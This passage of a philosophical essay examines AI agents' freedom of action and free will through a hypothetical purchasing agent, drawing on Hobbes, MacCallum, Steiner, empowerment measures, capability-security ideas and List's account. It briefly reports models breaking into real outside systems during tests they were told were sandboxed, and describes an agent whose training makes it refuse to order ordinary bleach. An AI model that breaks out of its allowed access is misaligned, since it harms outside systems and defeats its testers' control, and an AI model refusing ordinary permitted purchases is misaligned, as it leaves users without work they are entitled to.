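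Petersen compared his robots to retrievers, which are bred to enjoy fetching. Bales replies that labradors have plenty of desires that don't depend on people, and often want to go on fetching after their owners have had enough. He also rejects the defence that a servant cannot complain because it would otherwise not exist. He argues that an act can wrong people without leaving them worse off. For example, a husband may wrong his wife by changing her restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom, even if the meal does her no harm.

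### What depends on moral status

Most of these conclusions no longer hold if the agent has no moral status, as Schwitzgebel and Garza make explicit in the wording of their policies. A system without moral worth makes no mistake by failing to recognise any. Chomanski's objection about manipulation applies only if the designers disregard a person's capacity to reason. Petersen's defence becomes unnecessary because there is no one to wrong. Bales's arguments about self-respect and respect for agency no longer apply, and neither does his conclusion that we have strong moral reasons not to create willing servants.

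Part of Bales's case holds whether or not an agent matters morally. An agent lacks goal independence if everything it pursues depends on what somebody else currently wants. The purchasing agent therefore lacks goals of its own in much the same way as Robo-Jeeves does, but if it has no moral status, the firm does not wrong it by keeping it that way.

The same point shows that an agent with a built-in wish to serve can still have goals of its own. The laundry robot wants clean laundry, not whatever its owner wants. If the owner decided to keep a shirt unwashed as a souvenir, the laundry robot would still want to wash it, whereas Jeeves would not. A designer who wants a servant with no independent goals has to build one like Jeeves, whose goals follow its owner's. The laundry robot is useful only as long as people have dirty clothes, but it would still want to do laundry after that.

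A built-in wish to serve does not take independence away from an agent that has never had any other goals, because there are no earlier goals to remove. Mele imagines a dean who hypnotises Beth, a relaxed member of the department, so that she becomes as industrious as her colleague Ann. The two now have much the same values, but only Beth has lost the values she had before. Petersen and Bales both exclude such cases and consider only servants who have wanted to serve from the start. Bales notes, however, that machine learning may blur this line, because training can change desires that a system already has. If a model ever had goals of its own, a developer who then trained it to be a servant would be doing what the dean did to Beth.

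## Freedom of action as options and constraints

An agent can have freedom of action without having goals of its own. Suppose a courier carrying someone else's parcel can take either of two roads. If a landslide closes one of them, the courier has less freedom of action, although the parcel and the address are the same. We can therefore ask how free the purchasing agent is even though the firm set its goal.

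### Hobbes and Hume on liberty

Thomas Hobbes thought that agents are free if nothing outside them stops them from acting when they want to and refraining when they want to. David Hume defined liberty as a "power of acting or of not acting", depending on what we choose, and thought that everyone has it except prisoners in chains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* quotes both definitions, which require that the agent could do the act and could also leave it undone. A passenger who wants to stay on a train between stations is doing what she wants, but she isn't free to stay in Hume's sense, because she couldn't get off if she chose to.

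Free will is the capacity to choose between options and to control what one does. The encyclopedia distinguishes it from freedom of action with the example of Allison, who wakes from a nap and decides to walk her dog. She makes this choice freely, but she lacks the freedom of action to carry it out because a blizzard piled snow against her front door while she slept.

The reverse case is more controversial. Suppose there is no snow, but someone brainwashed Allison during her nap so that she would want to walk the dog. Nothing stops her from going, or would stop her from staying in if she wanted to. According to the encyclopedia, her walk is still not a free action, because the decision did not come from her free will. That is reasonable if a free action has to begin with a free choice. But she has freedom of action by Hobbes's and Hume's definitions, which describe what is open to her and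 not how she came to choose it. This narrower sense is more useful for software because it lets us ask what the purchasing agent is free to do without first settling whether software can have free will, or whether anything with determined behaviour could have done otherwise.

Both definitions mention a will, which the purchasing agent probably lacks, but they require only something in the agent that selects its actions. Here, the language model does that. The agent is free to order from a supplier if an order goes through when the model's output calls for one, and no order goes through otherwise.

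Philosophers in Hobbes's tradition tend to say that freedom means being able to do whatever one might want, not only what one currently wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that if freedom only required that nothing stop people from doing what they want, they could make themselves freer by wanting less, and a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free. This distinction matters for software because a developer can change what an agent pursues. If the firm blocked a supplier that the purchasing agent never chose, the agent's orders would stay the same, but it would have three options instead of four.

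### Free from what, and to do what?

People often distinguish freedom from interference, which they call negative, from freedom to do or become something, which they call positive. MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, argued that these are two parts of every claim about freedom. Such a claim always has the form

x is free from y to do z

where x is an agent, y is an obstacle and z is something to do or become. We often leave out a part because the context supplies it. "Free beer" mentions no agent at all, but it means that people are free from the usual need to pay to drink the beer.

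Leaving out part of the formula can mislead. MacCallum's example is the claim that Smith is free to leave the country because no law forbids it. But Smith may have no money for a ticket, or may have promised someone to stay. Whether the claim is true depends on which obstacles the speaker had in mind. Companies that advertise their agents as "free to act" also leave the obstacles unstated, and we can use the formula to specify them.

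| Agent (x) | Obstacle (y) | Act (z) | Free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent | The need for approval | Buy $200 of paper | Yes |
| The purchasing agent | The need for approval | Buy an $800 desk | No |
| The purchasing agent | A rule to take the lowest price | Choose a dearer supplier | Yes |
| The purchasing agent | A list of permitted contacts | Email a stranger | Yes |

MacCallum thought that many disputes about freedom are really about who or what x is. Some philosophers, for example, identify a person with a rational "higher self", and so count the person's own cravings as obstacles. A similar problem arises with software. If x is only the language model, the $500 limit is an obstacle outside the agent. If x also includes the program that runs the model, and that program enforces the limit, the limit is inside the agent, and we might compare it to a person's short arm instead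 of a locked door.

The agent's freedom should depend on what each part of the system does rather than on which computer runs the spending check. The model selects actions, and the limit then stops some of them. The limit is therefore an obstacle wherever it runs, even if it is part of the agent, just as a paralysed leg is part of a person and still stops her from walking.

### Four ways to block an act

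An agent may fail to do something because it lacks the ability, because it lacks a tool or access, because someone has forbidden the act, or because its training has disposed it not to. These cases can look the same to an observer because the act doesn't occur in any of them. They differ in what would happen if the model's output called for the act anyway.

| What blocks the act | Example | If the model's output called for it anyway |
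|---|---|---|
| No ability | Telling from a photograph whether a new paper will jam the printers | The agent would only be guessing |
| No tool or access | Buying an $800 desk without approval | The order would not go through |
| A prohibition | Buying from a supplier that the firm has told it to avoid | The order would go through |
| A trained disposition | Telling a supplier about a cheaper quote that does not exist | The email would go out |

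According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who define freedom as non-interference hold that only other people's conduct can make someone unfree. If a burglar locks me in a room, I am both unable and unfree to leave. If a snowdrift blocks my front door, I am only unable to leave, and Matthew Kramer adds that I am then neither free nor unfree to do so. Others, such as Amartya Sen, treat every inability as a lack of freedom, whatever its cause.

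Inability and unfreedom are harder to separate in software, because somebody chose nearly everything that an agent can do. The purchasing agent has no telephone, though an engineer could have connected one. Some philosophers say that a neighbour who could easily clear the snow from my door but doesn't makes me unfree, while others say that only actions can do that. If every such omission counted, the agent would be unfree to do anything that its engineers could have made possible but didn't, such as play chess. It seems better to ask why the tool is missing. The agent is unfree to call if the firm left out the telephone to keep it from calling suppliers, but merely unable to call if nobody thought of one. The difference is irrelevant to predicting what the agent will do, but it matters to anyone who wants to know who restricted the agent.

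A prohibition does not make an act impossible, so the philosopher Hillel Steiner concludes that neither laws nor threats make anyone unfree to do the forbidden act. Even a robber who demands "your money or your life" leaves the victim able to refuse, and takes away freedom only by carrying out the threat. This seems to imply that laws leave people's freedom untouched, but Ian Carter answers that a law with a penalty removes combinations of acts. For example, a person can steal a car or spend next week at home, but may not be able to do both.

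We can count such combinations for the purchasing agent. On each night it can order from one of four suppliers or order nothing, so over two nights it has 5 × 5 = 25 possible sequences. Now suppose that the firm forbids two of the suppliers and switches the agent off the morning after any breach. If the agent obeys on the first night, it has three options then and five on the second, which gives 15 sequences. If it breaches the rule on the first night, it can do so in two ways, and nothing follows on the second. The total is therefore

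3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17

The penalty removes eight of the 25 sequences, although each supplier remains available on the first night. If the firm forbids the two suppliers but does nothing about a breach, all 25 sequences remain.

When an unenforced instruction works, it is because the developer trained the model to follow instructions. A prohibition on software therefore depends on that training, unless the firm backs it with a penalty or a block.

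### Constraint or character?

Suppose the developer trained the purchasing agent's model not to deceive people. The agent could probably get discounts by inventing quotes from rival suppliers, but it never does. Has the training taken away its freedom to lie, or is the agent just honest?

One reason to call the disposition a constraint is that somebody else produced it to prevent certain acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an obstacle's location from its source. Brainwashing, for example, creates an internal obstacle with an external source, and training might do the same. The case of the contented slave also seems to support this view, since an owner does not free a slave by removing her wish to leave.

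But the slave is unfree because her owner would stop her if she tried to leave, however contented she is. Nothing would stop the honest agent in this way. If the model's output contained the lie, the email would go out. Similarly, a shopkeeper's parents may have raised him so well that he would never cheat a customer, but we wouldn't say that he lacks the freedom to cheat. His honesty is part of his character even though his parents instilled it to prevent dishonest acts.

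Some dispositions, however, do seem to take freedom away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who turns right at a crossroads because he is desperate for cigarettes, although he knows he will probably miss an important train. The other roads are open, but he feels controlled by his craving. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, argues that such cases call for measuring how accessible each option is, as well as whether it is available. On this view, an option that a person can choose only by overcoming a strong temptation adds less to her freedom than one she can choose easily.

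The smoker's craving reduces his freedom because it defeats his own judgement about what to do. A low probability of choosing something does not reduce freedom by itself. Most people would almost never eat a handful of gravel, but they are free to do it. Likewise, lying is available to the purchasing agent, and a low probability that it will lie is not enough to make lying hardly accessible to it.

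We should therefore look for a disposition that conflicts with the rest of the agent's decision-making. Suppose training has left the model with a tendency to refuse any message that mentions a dangerous chemical, and the firm needs bleach for its kitchen. In its output, the agent plans to order bleach, refuses to write the order, and then returns to the plan. It refuses no matter how ordinary the purpose is, much as the brainwashed Allison would try to walk her dog even after seeing a blizzard on the news. Because this disposition obstructs something the agent is otherwise pursuing, it makes sense to call it a constraint.

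The agent's honesty differs from its refusal to order bleach if it responds to circumstances. For example, the agent might decline to invent a quote but mention a real one and use it to bargain hard. Its honesty then helps determine which actions the agent selects, so it is part of the agent's character, as far as software has one. If its honesty instead blocked every email containing the word "quote", it would be more like the refusal to order bleach.

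A separate program could also keep the agent's emails honest by reading each message and deleting any that contained a lie. That would be a constraint, because it would stop acts the model had already selected. If the firm removed the program, the agent could lie immediately. A model with a trained disposition to be honest has no such part to remove, so the developer would have to retrain it to change that disposition.

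The developer keeps its power over the agent even if the agent's honesty is treated as character. Only the firm's spending limit reduces the agent's freedom of action, but the developer's training determines what the agent will do with the options that are left, so the developer arguably has more influence than the firm.

### What an agent can do through others

In computer security, Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions are the actions it can perform directly on the things it has access to. Its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those through other programs.

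In one example, a program called Alice has permission to read a file of passwords and to send messages to a program called Bob, which does not have permission to read the file. If Alice copies the file into those messages, Bob can find out what it contains without opening it. Bob then has authority to read the file but no permission. That authority depends partly on Alice's behavior, and Bob loses it if Alice stops sending copies.

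Miller and Shapiro use "permission" to mean that nothing prevents an agent from doing something, whether or not it is allowed to. A visitor who finds an office unlocked has permission in this sense to read the papers on the desk, even though she may not be allowed to. We therefore need to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do, what it can do directly, and what it can bring about through others.

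| Act | Allowed? | Directly possible? | Possible through others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from a supplier that the firm has forbidden but not blocked | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buy an $800 desk | With a manager's agreement | No | Yes, if a manager agrees |
| Buy goods from a fifth company | Nobody has said | No | Yes, if one of the four suppliers resells them |
| Find out an employee's salary | No | No | Yes, if someone answers its email |

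People can also be wrong when they tell an agent what its options are. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the testers believed this was accurate, but the models could still reach the real systems.

The purchasing agent's email tool looks more important than its payment tool when we consider authority as well as permission. A $500 limit tightly restricts the payment tool, but email is free to send and has no limit on recipients. Each person who reads a message from the agent can do things that the agent cannot, so the agent may have a lot of authority despite having few permissions.

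An agent's authority, meaning the effects it can cause, depends on people's behaviour as well as on the software. Miller and Shapiro explain that someone who knows only which programs have access to what can answer a reliable "no" or a "maybe" when asked whether a program could cause a certain effect. Narrowing down the maybes requires knowing how others will respond. For example, an agent without email cannot learn a salary by emailing a clerk, but if it has email, the answer depends on what the clerk does. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of permission, authority and several such bounds.

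Miller and Shapiro advise giving each program the least authority it needs. They point out that a game of solitaire usually runs with all of its user's authority, so it could search the user's email and sell what it finds without breaking any rule of the operating system. They also compare two Unix commands that produce the same copy of a file. One receives the names of two files and opens them itself, so it must be able to open any file that the user can. The other receives two files that the user's system has already opened, and it needs no other authority. A firm has a similar choice between giving its agent a company credit card and giving it one that works only at four suppliers.

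Options that depend on other people's agreement add to what an agent can bring about, but the agent doesn't control them as it controls options it can take alone. The purchasing agent can place a $200 order even if others at the firm object, but it can get the desk only if a manager agrees. The agent is free to ask for the desk, but it would be misleading to call it free to buy the desk. Other people can also withdraw some of the options an agent can take alone, and whether this makes the agent less free is a separate question.

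### Counting options

So far we have asked whether an agent is free to do a particular thing. People also say that one agent is freer than another, and the obvious way to check this is to count their options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that we have to do exactly that if we accept three plausible axioms. As Cote describes them, the axioms are:

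1. Anyone with only one option has no freedom of choice, so all such people are equally unfree.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. If two people receive the same new option, their ranking relative to each other does not change.

The theorem states that only one ranking satisfies all three. In symbols, a set of options A offers at least as much freedom as a set B when

|A| ≥ |B|

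where |A| is the number of options in A.

An example with four suppliers, a, b, c and d, shows the reasoning. A buyer who can use only a is as free as one who can use only c. If both gain b, they must still be equally free, so the pair {a, b} offers as much freedom as {b, c}. Similarly, a buyer with only b is as free as one with only d, and if both gain c, {b, c} offers as much freedom as {c, d}. So {a, b} offers as much freedom as {c, d}, even though the two pairs have no supplier in common. Three suppliers also always offer more freedom than two, because {a, b} offers more than b alone, and adding c to both gives {a, b, c} more than {b, c}. Repeating these steps extends the results to sets of any size.

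This result surprised economists because it is so crude. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting naive. In one of their examples, one traveller can go by train or by car, and another can go by blue car or by red car. Counting ranks them equal because of the third axiom, although the first clearly has more choice. Someone who can travel only by train is as unfree as someone who can travel only by blue car. When both get a red car, the axiom requires them to stay equal, even though the train traveller gains a new way to travel and the other gains only a new colour.

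Sen objected that counting options ignores what they are like. He thought that someone with several interesting ways to live gains no freedom from the added option of being beheaded at dawn. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested that a new option should count only if some reasonable person could prefer it to the existing ones.

Building variety into the ranking is difficult. One natural rule is that a new option adds more freedom the more it differs from the most similar existing option. Cote reports a proof by van Hees that, with four or more options, no ranking can follow this rule and still be consistent, meaning that if one set beats a second and the second beats a third, then the first beats the third. This result applies to the purchasing agent, which has five options.

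Counting also leaves out why an option is missing. Steiner's measure tries to include this by comparing the acts that a person can perform with the acts that others prevent:

F / (F + U)

Steiner's formula measures freedom as F/(F + U), where F is the number of acts that nobody prevents and U is the number that somebody prevents. If the firm blocks two of the purchasing agent's five suppliers, the agent scores 3/5. If a flood closes those two suppliers instead, the score stays at 1 because nobody has prevented anything. This fits the view that only people can make someone unfree. But if nobody prevented anything, an agent with five options and one with fifty would both score 1, though most people would call the second one freer. Cote points out that F − U would satisfy the principles behind Steiner's formula just as well and would rank the second agent higher.

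### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure of how much the actions of an artificial agent or organism can affect what happens later. They borrowed the engineering concept of channel capacity, which is the most information that a channel such as a telephone line can carry. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions to a later state, which in their version is what the agent's sensors pick up.

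Let A be the agent's action and S′ the later state. Empowerment is

E = max I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action and the later state, or how much someone would learn about the action by seeing that state. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, and "max" means using the frequencies that make it largest. Empowerment therefore measures the difference the agent could make, even if it always does the same thing. When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results, measured in bits. An agent that can bring about two results has one bit, and one that can bring about four has two.

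On a single night, the purchasing agent can bring about five results, since it can order from any of four suppliers or from none. Its empowerment is

log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits

If the firm blocks two suppliers, three results remain possible and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the firm forbids the same two suppliers without blocking them, all five results remain possible and empowerment stays at 2.32 bits, although only three results are allowed. Training the agent to avoid the two suppliers would not change either figure.

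| Situation | Possible results | Allowed results | Results that occur in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5 (2.32 bits) | 5 | Up to 5 |
| The firm blocks two suppliers | 3 (1.58 bits) | 3 | Up to 3 |
| The firm forbids two suppliers | 5 (2.32 bits) | 3 | Up to 3, if the agent obeys |
| Training makes the agent avoid two suppliers | 5 (2.32 bits) | 5 | Up to 3 |

Someone who watched the orders for a year might see the same three results in each of the last three situations. To tell the situations apart, an investigator would have to find out what happens when the model's output calls for one of the missing orders.

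A measure of what agents actually do would not capture this difference. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz define a robot's "behaviour potential" as all the courses of events that its program would produce from any starting point within a time limit. Its "success potential" is the part that reaches the goal, and the ratio of the two measures how rarely the robot needs help. Their thermostat gets a perfect score, although its behaviour potential is tiny. Because behaviour potential depends on the program, a disposition to avoid two suppliers would shrink it just as a block would. Behaviour potential is useful for predicting what an agent will do, while empowerment is closer to what Hobbes and Hume meant by freedom.

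Empowerment has an advantage over counting options when results are uncertain. Imagine an agent that can only order from one supplier or do nothing. If orders always go through, it has two distinct results and one bit of empowerment. If half of its orders are lost without trace, no delivery might mean either that it ordered nothing or that its order was lost. Its empowerment falls to about 0.32 bits, even though it still has two options. The drop seems right, because an option that often fails gives an agent less control over what happens.

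### Trivial options and worthless ones

The objection about red and blue cars also applies to empowerment. Suppose the purchasing agent can add an eight-letter reference to each order. There are 26⁸ such references, or about 209 billion, so the choice of reference is worth 37.6 bits. Together with the choice of four suppliers, this raises the agent's empowerment from 2.32 to about 39.6 bits. If the firm then blocks two of the suppliers, empowerment falls by only one bit, to 38.6, even though the agent has lost half of its suppliers.

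We can avoid this by leaving the reference out of the later state, but then somebody has to decide what else to leave out, and that decision can change the answer. If all that matters is whether the firm has paper in the morning, the four suppliers lead to the same result. The agent can then bring about two results, paper or no paper, so it has one bit of empowerment, and it still has one bit after the firm blocks two suppliers. Floridi and Sanders's definition of an agent has a similar problem, because it depends on the observer's level of abstraction. Neither figure is wrong, but comparing two agents' freedom in bits requires saying which results count as different.

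Carter hoped to solve the problem of trivial options without relying on anyone's judgement of what matters. He proposed measuring how much space and time an act and its foreseeable consequences take up. Two brands of detergent lead to much the same events, so a second brand would add little freedom. Cote objects that watching a film, marking essays and playing chess are very different activities, yet they take up nearly the same space because someone can do them all without leaving a chair. The objection is even stronger for software, because almost everything the purchasing agent does begins with a short message from the same computer.

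Cote suggests counting two options as different to the extent that people would be likely to care which one they got. This does not require us to say which option is better. Hardly anyone would care whether an order had the reference QXBTLMPA or QXBTLMPB, so having both available would add almost nothing to the measure. If a dishonest supplier had agreed on a secret code with someone at the firm, the difference might matter a great deal, and the measure would reflect that. The measure depends on people's interests, but surely it should, because those interests are what make an option significant.

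The number of bits doesn't depend on how good the options are, so four fraudulent suppliers give the agent the same 2.32 bits as four honest ones. The philosopher Charles Taylor would object that freedom is important to us only because we have purposes, so a person is freer if she can pursue more important purposes. Carter replies that this makes the idea of freedom redundant, because we already have a reason to provide a valuable option without calling it an increase in freedom. He also thinks people value freedom without a particular use in mind, as prisoners do on the day of their release.

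Cote agrees with Carter that the quality of the options does not change how much freedom someone has, but holds that it affects how valuable that freedom is. This is also the better way to describe software, because it lets us say that an agent has a lot of freedom and that this is bad. A prisoner may be glad of options she will never use. The purchasing agent cannot benefit in that way unless it has interests, so the value of its options is mostly their value to people. If the firm added a fraudulent fifth supplier to the list, the agent's empowerment would rise from 2.32 to 2.58 bits, but the firm could lose up to $500 a night.

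## Whether the agent could have done otherwise

The purchasing agent can order from any of its four suppliers, because an order goes through if the model's output calls for it. But a program produces that output. If the program and the night's input together fix that the output will name supplier A, the agent may seem to have had no choice, even though the other three suppliers would have taken its order. We can state this worry as an argument:

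1. An agent chooses freely only if it could have done otherwise.
2. If something fixes in advance what an agent will do, the agent could not have done otherwise.
3. The program and its input fix in advance what the purchasing agent will do.
4. Therefore, the purchasing agent does not choose freely.

The conclusion is about free will, not freedom of action. Even if it is true, an agent with four suppliers has more options than one with two.

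Philosophers have long made the same argument about people, with nature in place of the program. Determinism is the thesis that the distant past and the laws of nature make every event inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out the argument that if determinism is true, nobody acts of their own free will. Physicists have not settled whether the universe is deterministic, but engineers can set up a language model to always return the same output for the same input. Premise 3 is therefore easier to establish for software than for people.

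Compatibilists hold that free will is compatible with determinism, so they have to reject one of the first two premises. Daniel Dennett sometimes rejected the first, that free choice requires the ability to do otherwise. His example was Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and reportedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett thought Luther chose freely because he was the author of his act, even if he could not have acted otherwise. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. This seems the better reading, because Luther was physically able to recant, unlike a man whose jaw had locked.

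### Would it have, if it had chosen to?

Other compatibilists reject premise 2, that an agent whose behaviour is fixed could not have done otherwise. The traditional way to do this, which goes back to Hume, is the conditional analysis:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to.

Some versions use "chose" or "wanted" instead of "tried". On this analysis, someone could have done otherwise even if determinism is true, because it can be true that they would have acted differently after a different choice even if they were never going to make that choice. The purchasing agent ordered from A but could have ordered from B, because the order would have gone to B if the output had named B. It could not have bought an $800 desk without approval.

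The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) quotes a well-known counterexample to the conditional analysis that Keith Lehrer published in 1968. Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The conditional analysis implies that he can take one, because he would take one if he chose to. But his aversion prevents him from choosing to, so he cannot take one.

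The same thing can happen in software, as when the agent planned to order bleach but its training made it refuse to write the order. If its output had contained the order, the bleach would have arrived. The conditional analysis therefore implies that the agent could have ordered bleach, which is false in the sense that matters to the firm.

Philosophers have tried to repair the analysis. Davidson replaced trying with having desires and beliefs that would make the act reasonable, but someone with Lehrer's aversion cannot have the desire either. Christopher Peacocke added that the person's trying must be a close possibility, one we cannot safely rule out. But suppose the aversion is an unpredictable mood that may lift at any moment. Trying is then a close possibility, yet the person still cannot take the candy while the mood lasts. A more recent approach treats abilities as dispositions to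 do something when one tries to, but Vetter and Jaster argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that this approach has some of the same problems.

The conditional analysis works well as a test of what happens after the model produces its output, which is why we could use it for freedom of action. But it doesn't test whether the output itself could have been different, which is the subject of the argument from a fixed program.

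### List's three conditions

List accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 2 without using the conditional analysis. He proposes that an agent has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action it could take.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

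List takes these conditions from how we judge people in ordinary life. A court that tries someone for a planned crime asks whether she was sleepwalking, because a sleepwalker does not choose or control her actions in the normal way. It does not ask whether she could break the laws of nature or whether she chose her own character.

The first condition repeats List's account of agency, so it raises the same doubt about whether a language model believes anything. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that training a model to predict text may give it beliefs as a by-product, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates. Such findings make it more plausible that a model could represent a price, but somebody would still have to check whether the purchasing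 agent's model does.

List's argument for alternative possibilities starts from how we explain what agents do. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them in light of her goals, and picked one on that basis. If only one vote had been possible, she would have had nothing to compare. We also usually want to know why someone did one thing rather than another. To explain why the purchasing agent ordered from A rather than B, we have to assume it could have ordered from B. List concludes that if the best explanation of a system treats it as an intentional agent, we have good reason to think it has options.

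He explains causal control with two counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose the purchasing agent orders from A because it represents A as the cheapest supplier. That state is what List calls a difference-making cause of the order if both of these are true:

1. If the agent had not represented A as the cheapest, it would not have ordered from A.
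2. If it had represented A as the cheapest in other similar circumstances, it would also have ordered from A.

The representation of the price explains the order better than the exact state of the computer does, because the order changes when the representation changes. The exact state, down to the last number in memory, might seem to be the real cause, but it usually fails the first counterfactual. If the program had started a second later, many of those numbers would have been different, and the agent would still have ordered from A.

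An investigator can also test the counterfactuals. If the agent still orders from A after A doubles its price, it fails List's third condition for this choice, whatever reason it outputs and even if it meets the other two.

### Options in a fixed program

A critic could accept that we explain the agent's behaviour by referring to options but deny that the options are real, because the program allows only one result. Christian List answers that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another.

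Suppose A and B charge the same price one night and deliver equally fast. At the level of agency, we can describe the situation by saying that the agent needs paper and represents the two suppliers as equally good. Many exact inputs fit this description, since they may differ in the order of the supplier list or in the time of the request. The program might treat four of them like this:

| Exact input | Description at the level of agency | Order goes to |
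|---|---|---|
| A listed first, 2:00 | Needs paper; A and B equally good | A |
| A listed first, 2:01 | Needs paper; A and B equally good | A |
| B listed first, 2:00 | Needs paper; A and B equally good | B |
| B listed first, 2:01 | Needs paper; A and B equally good | A |

Each exact input leads to only one order, so the program is deterministic. But given only the agent's state, as described in the middle column, two different orders are possible. List thinks this is the kind of possibility that matters for free will, because agents, rather than memory chips, make choices. For the same reason, he attributes free will to the whole system that makes choices, not to the computer that runs it.

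Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, agrees that the two levels can differ in this way but denies that this removes the worry. He imagines a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surrounding surface. The physics is deterministic, but small differences between firings send some atoms through and not others. By List's reasoning, either light could come on at any firing. But if a detector shows that an atom in flight will pass through the slit, it seems wrong to say that this atom could still turn on the green light. Wright draws the same conclusion about a man in London who thinks on Friday that he could visit Manchester the next day. If the atoms in his body were always going to be in London on Saturday, it is hard to see how he could have gone.

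Wright's objection is more practical for software, because an engineer can save the purchasing agent's exact input and run the program again, while nobody can track every atom in a shopper. If the agent orders from A every time, the engineer has good reason to say that it could not have ordered from B that night with that input.

The engineer is right about that, but the same would be true of a program that contained only A's address and always bought from A. The firm wants to tell the two programs apart, so it has to ask what each would do if the list were in a different order or B were cheaper. List's notion of possibility allows that question, and so gives us a useful sense in which a deterministic agent has options.

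Wright's other objection is that an explanation of behaviour may not justify blame. An anthropologist can explain an ancient ritual by what people believed about their gods without showing that the ritual was justified. Similarly, economists can explain purchases by referring to buyers' options without showing that those options make anyone responsible. List replied in correspondence that responsibility also belongs to the level of agency, so we should look for its conditions there. Wright answers that our ordinary idea of responsibility may include a condition that determinism rules out, and that nothing in List's argument excludes this. Wright seems to be right on that narrower point.

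### Predictable choices

List argues that a system can have free will even if we can predict what it will do, though some people disagree. He uses himself as an example. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant. They can predict this because they know his reasons, and he could still order wine.

This makes sense, but it raises a difficulty for his account of levels. Suppose A is $20 cheaper than B, and the purchasing agent orders from A for every exact input that fits this description. Every row of the table would then lead to A, so the description at the level of agency would allow only one result. In *Free Will: Real or Illusion* (2020), a debate between List and two critics, the philosopher Gregg Caruso makes a similar point about Luther. He argues that if Luther's character and reasons settled what he did, he could not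 have done otherwise given his psychology, and that if they did not, his refusal was partly luck.

List answers that several acts can be possible for an agent while one stands out because the agent endorses it. In the case of the cheaper supplier, the table no longer helps him defend this, so he has to rely on his argument that explanations of choice presuppose options. That argument is less decisive, because we may need to mention supplier B to explain the choice even if the agent, given its goals and the prices, was never going to choose B. But we can still say that the agent would have chosen B if B had been cheaper, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether an agent had a choice between two suppliers.

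### Switching off the randomness

So far we have supposed that the same input always leads to the same order, but many language models run with some randomness. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and another part of the software picks one. It can either sample, which means drawing a piece at random according to the probabilities, or always take the most probable piece, a setting engineers call a temperature of zero.

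Suppose the purchasing agent's choice comes down to a single word, and the model gives supplier A a probability of 0.9 and supplier B a probability of 0.1. If the firm repeated that night thirty times with sampling on, B would get about three of the orders. The chance that B would get none is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. With sampling off, A would get all thirty. It may look as if the switch has taken away the agent's freedom to choose B.

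The agent has as much freedom of action as before, since B would still accept an order. The conditional analysis also gives the same result either way, because the order would go to B if the output named B.

Turning sampling off does not remove free will in List's sense either. He stresses that having options is not the same as being random. If the model favours A because A is cheaper, sampling makes the agent act against that reason one time in ten. With sampling off, the agent acts on that reason every time, which satisfies the second of List's counterfactuals better than before. The agent is still not tied to A, because if B cut its price and the model then gave B a probability of 0.8, the agent would order from B every time.

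The purchasing agent's ability to order from B doesn't depend on random sampling. If the firm asks for B, the model will give nearly all the probability to B, so the agent can order from B on request with sampling on or off. If it could order from B only when the random draw came out that way, it would be like the person in Anthony Kenny's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who draws from a face-down pack of cards. That person can pick a card that is red or black, but cannot pick a red card on request.

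Ordinary sampling would not satisfy someone who insists that a free agent must be able to do otherwise with everything held exactly the same. The software usually gets its random numbers from a calculation that begins with a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same draw. An engineer could connect the software to a truly random source, such as radioactive decay, but this would invite a different objection. Caruso imagines Farah, who has good reasons both to attend a meeting and to spend the day with a visiting friend. If her decision is truly undetermined and God replayed history, she might decide differently. Nothing about her would explain the difference, so Caruso concludes that her decision is a matter of luck. Likewise, nothing about the purchasing agent would explain why B got an order on the fourth night rather than the fifth.

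In *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), Porter removed the randomness from a language model's answers by setting its temperature to zero. Porter gave the model moral dilemmas and then changed the circumstances, for example by adding a personal relationship. The model revised its judgements, and Porter concluded that a deterministic system can have a degree of free will that consists in responding to reasons. The experiment shows that a model's answers can change with the circumstances when no chance is involved. It is weaker evidence that the model was responding to reasons, because a change of wording can also change an output. Separating these two explanations would require comparing the effects of morally important changes with those of trivial changes of about the same length.

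### A game player and a drone

Martela (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that some existing agents already meet List's three conditions. He considers agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a way to carry out plans. His two cases are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imagined killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft.

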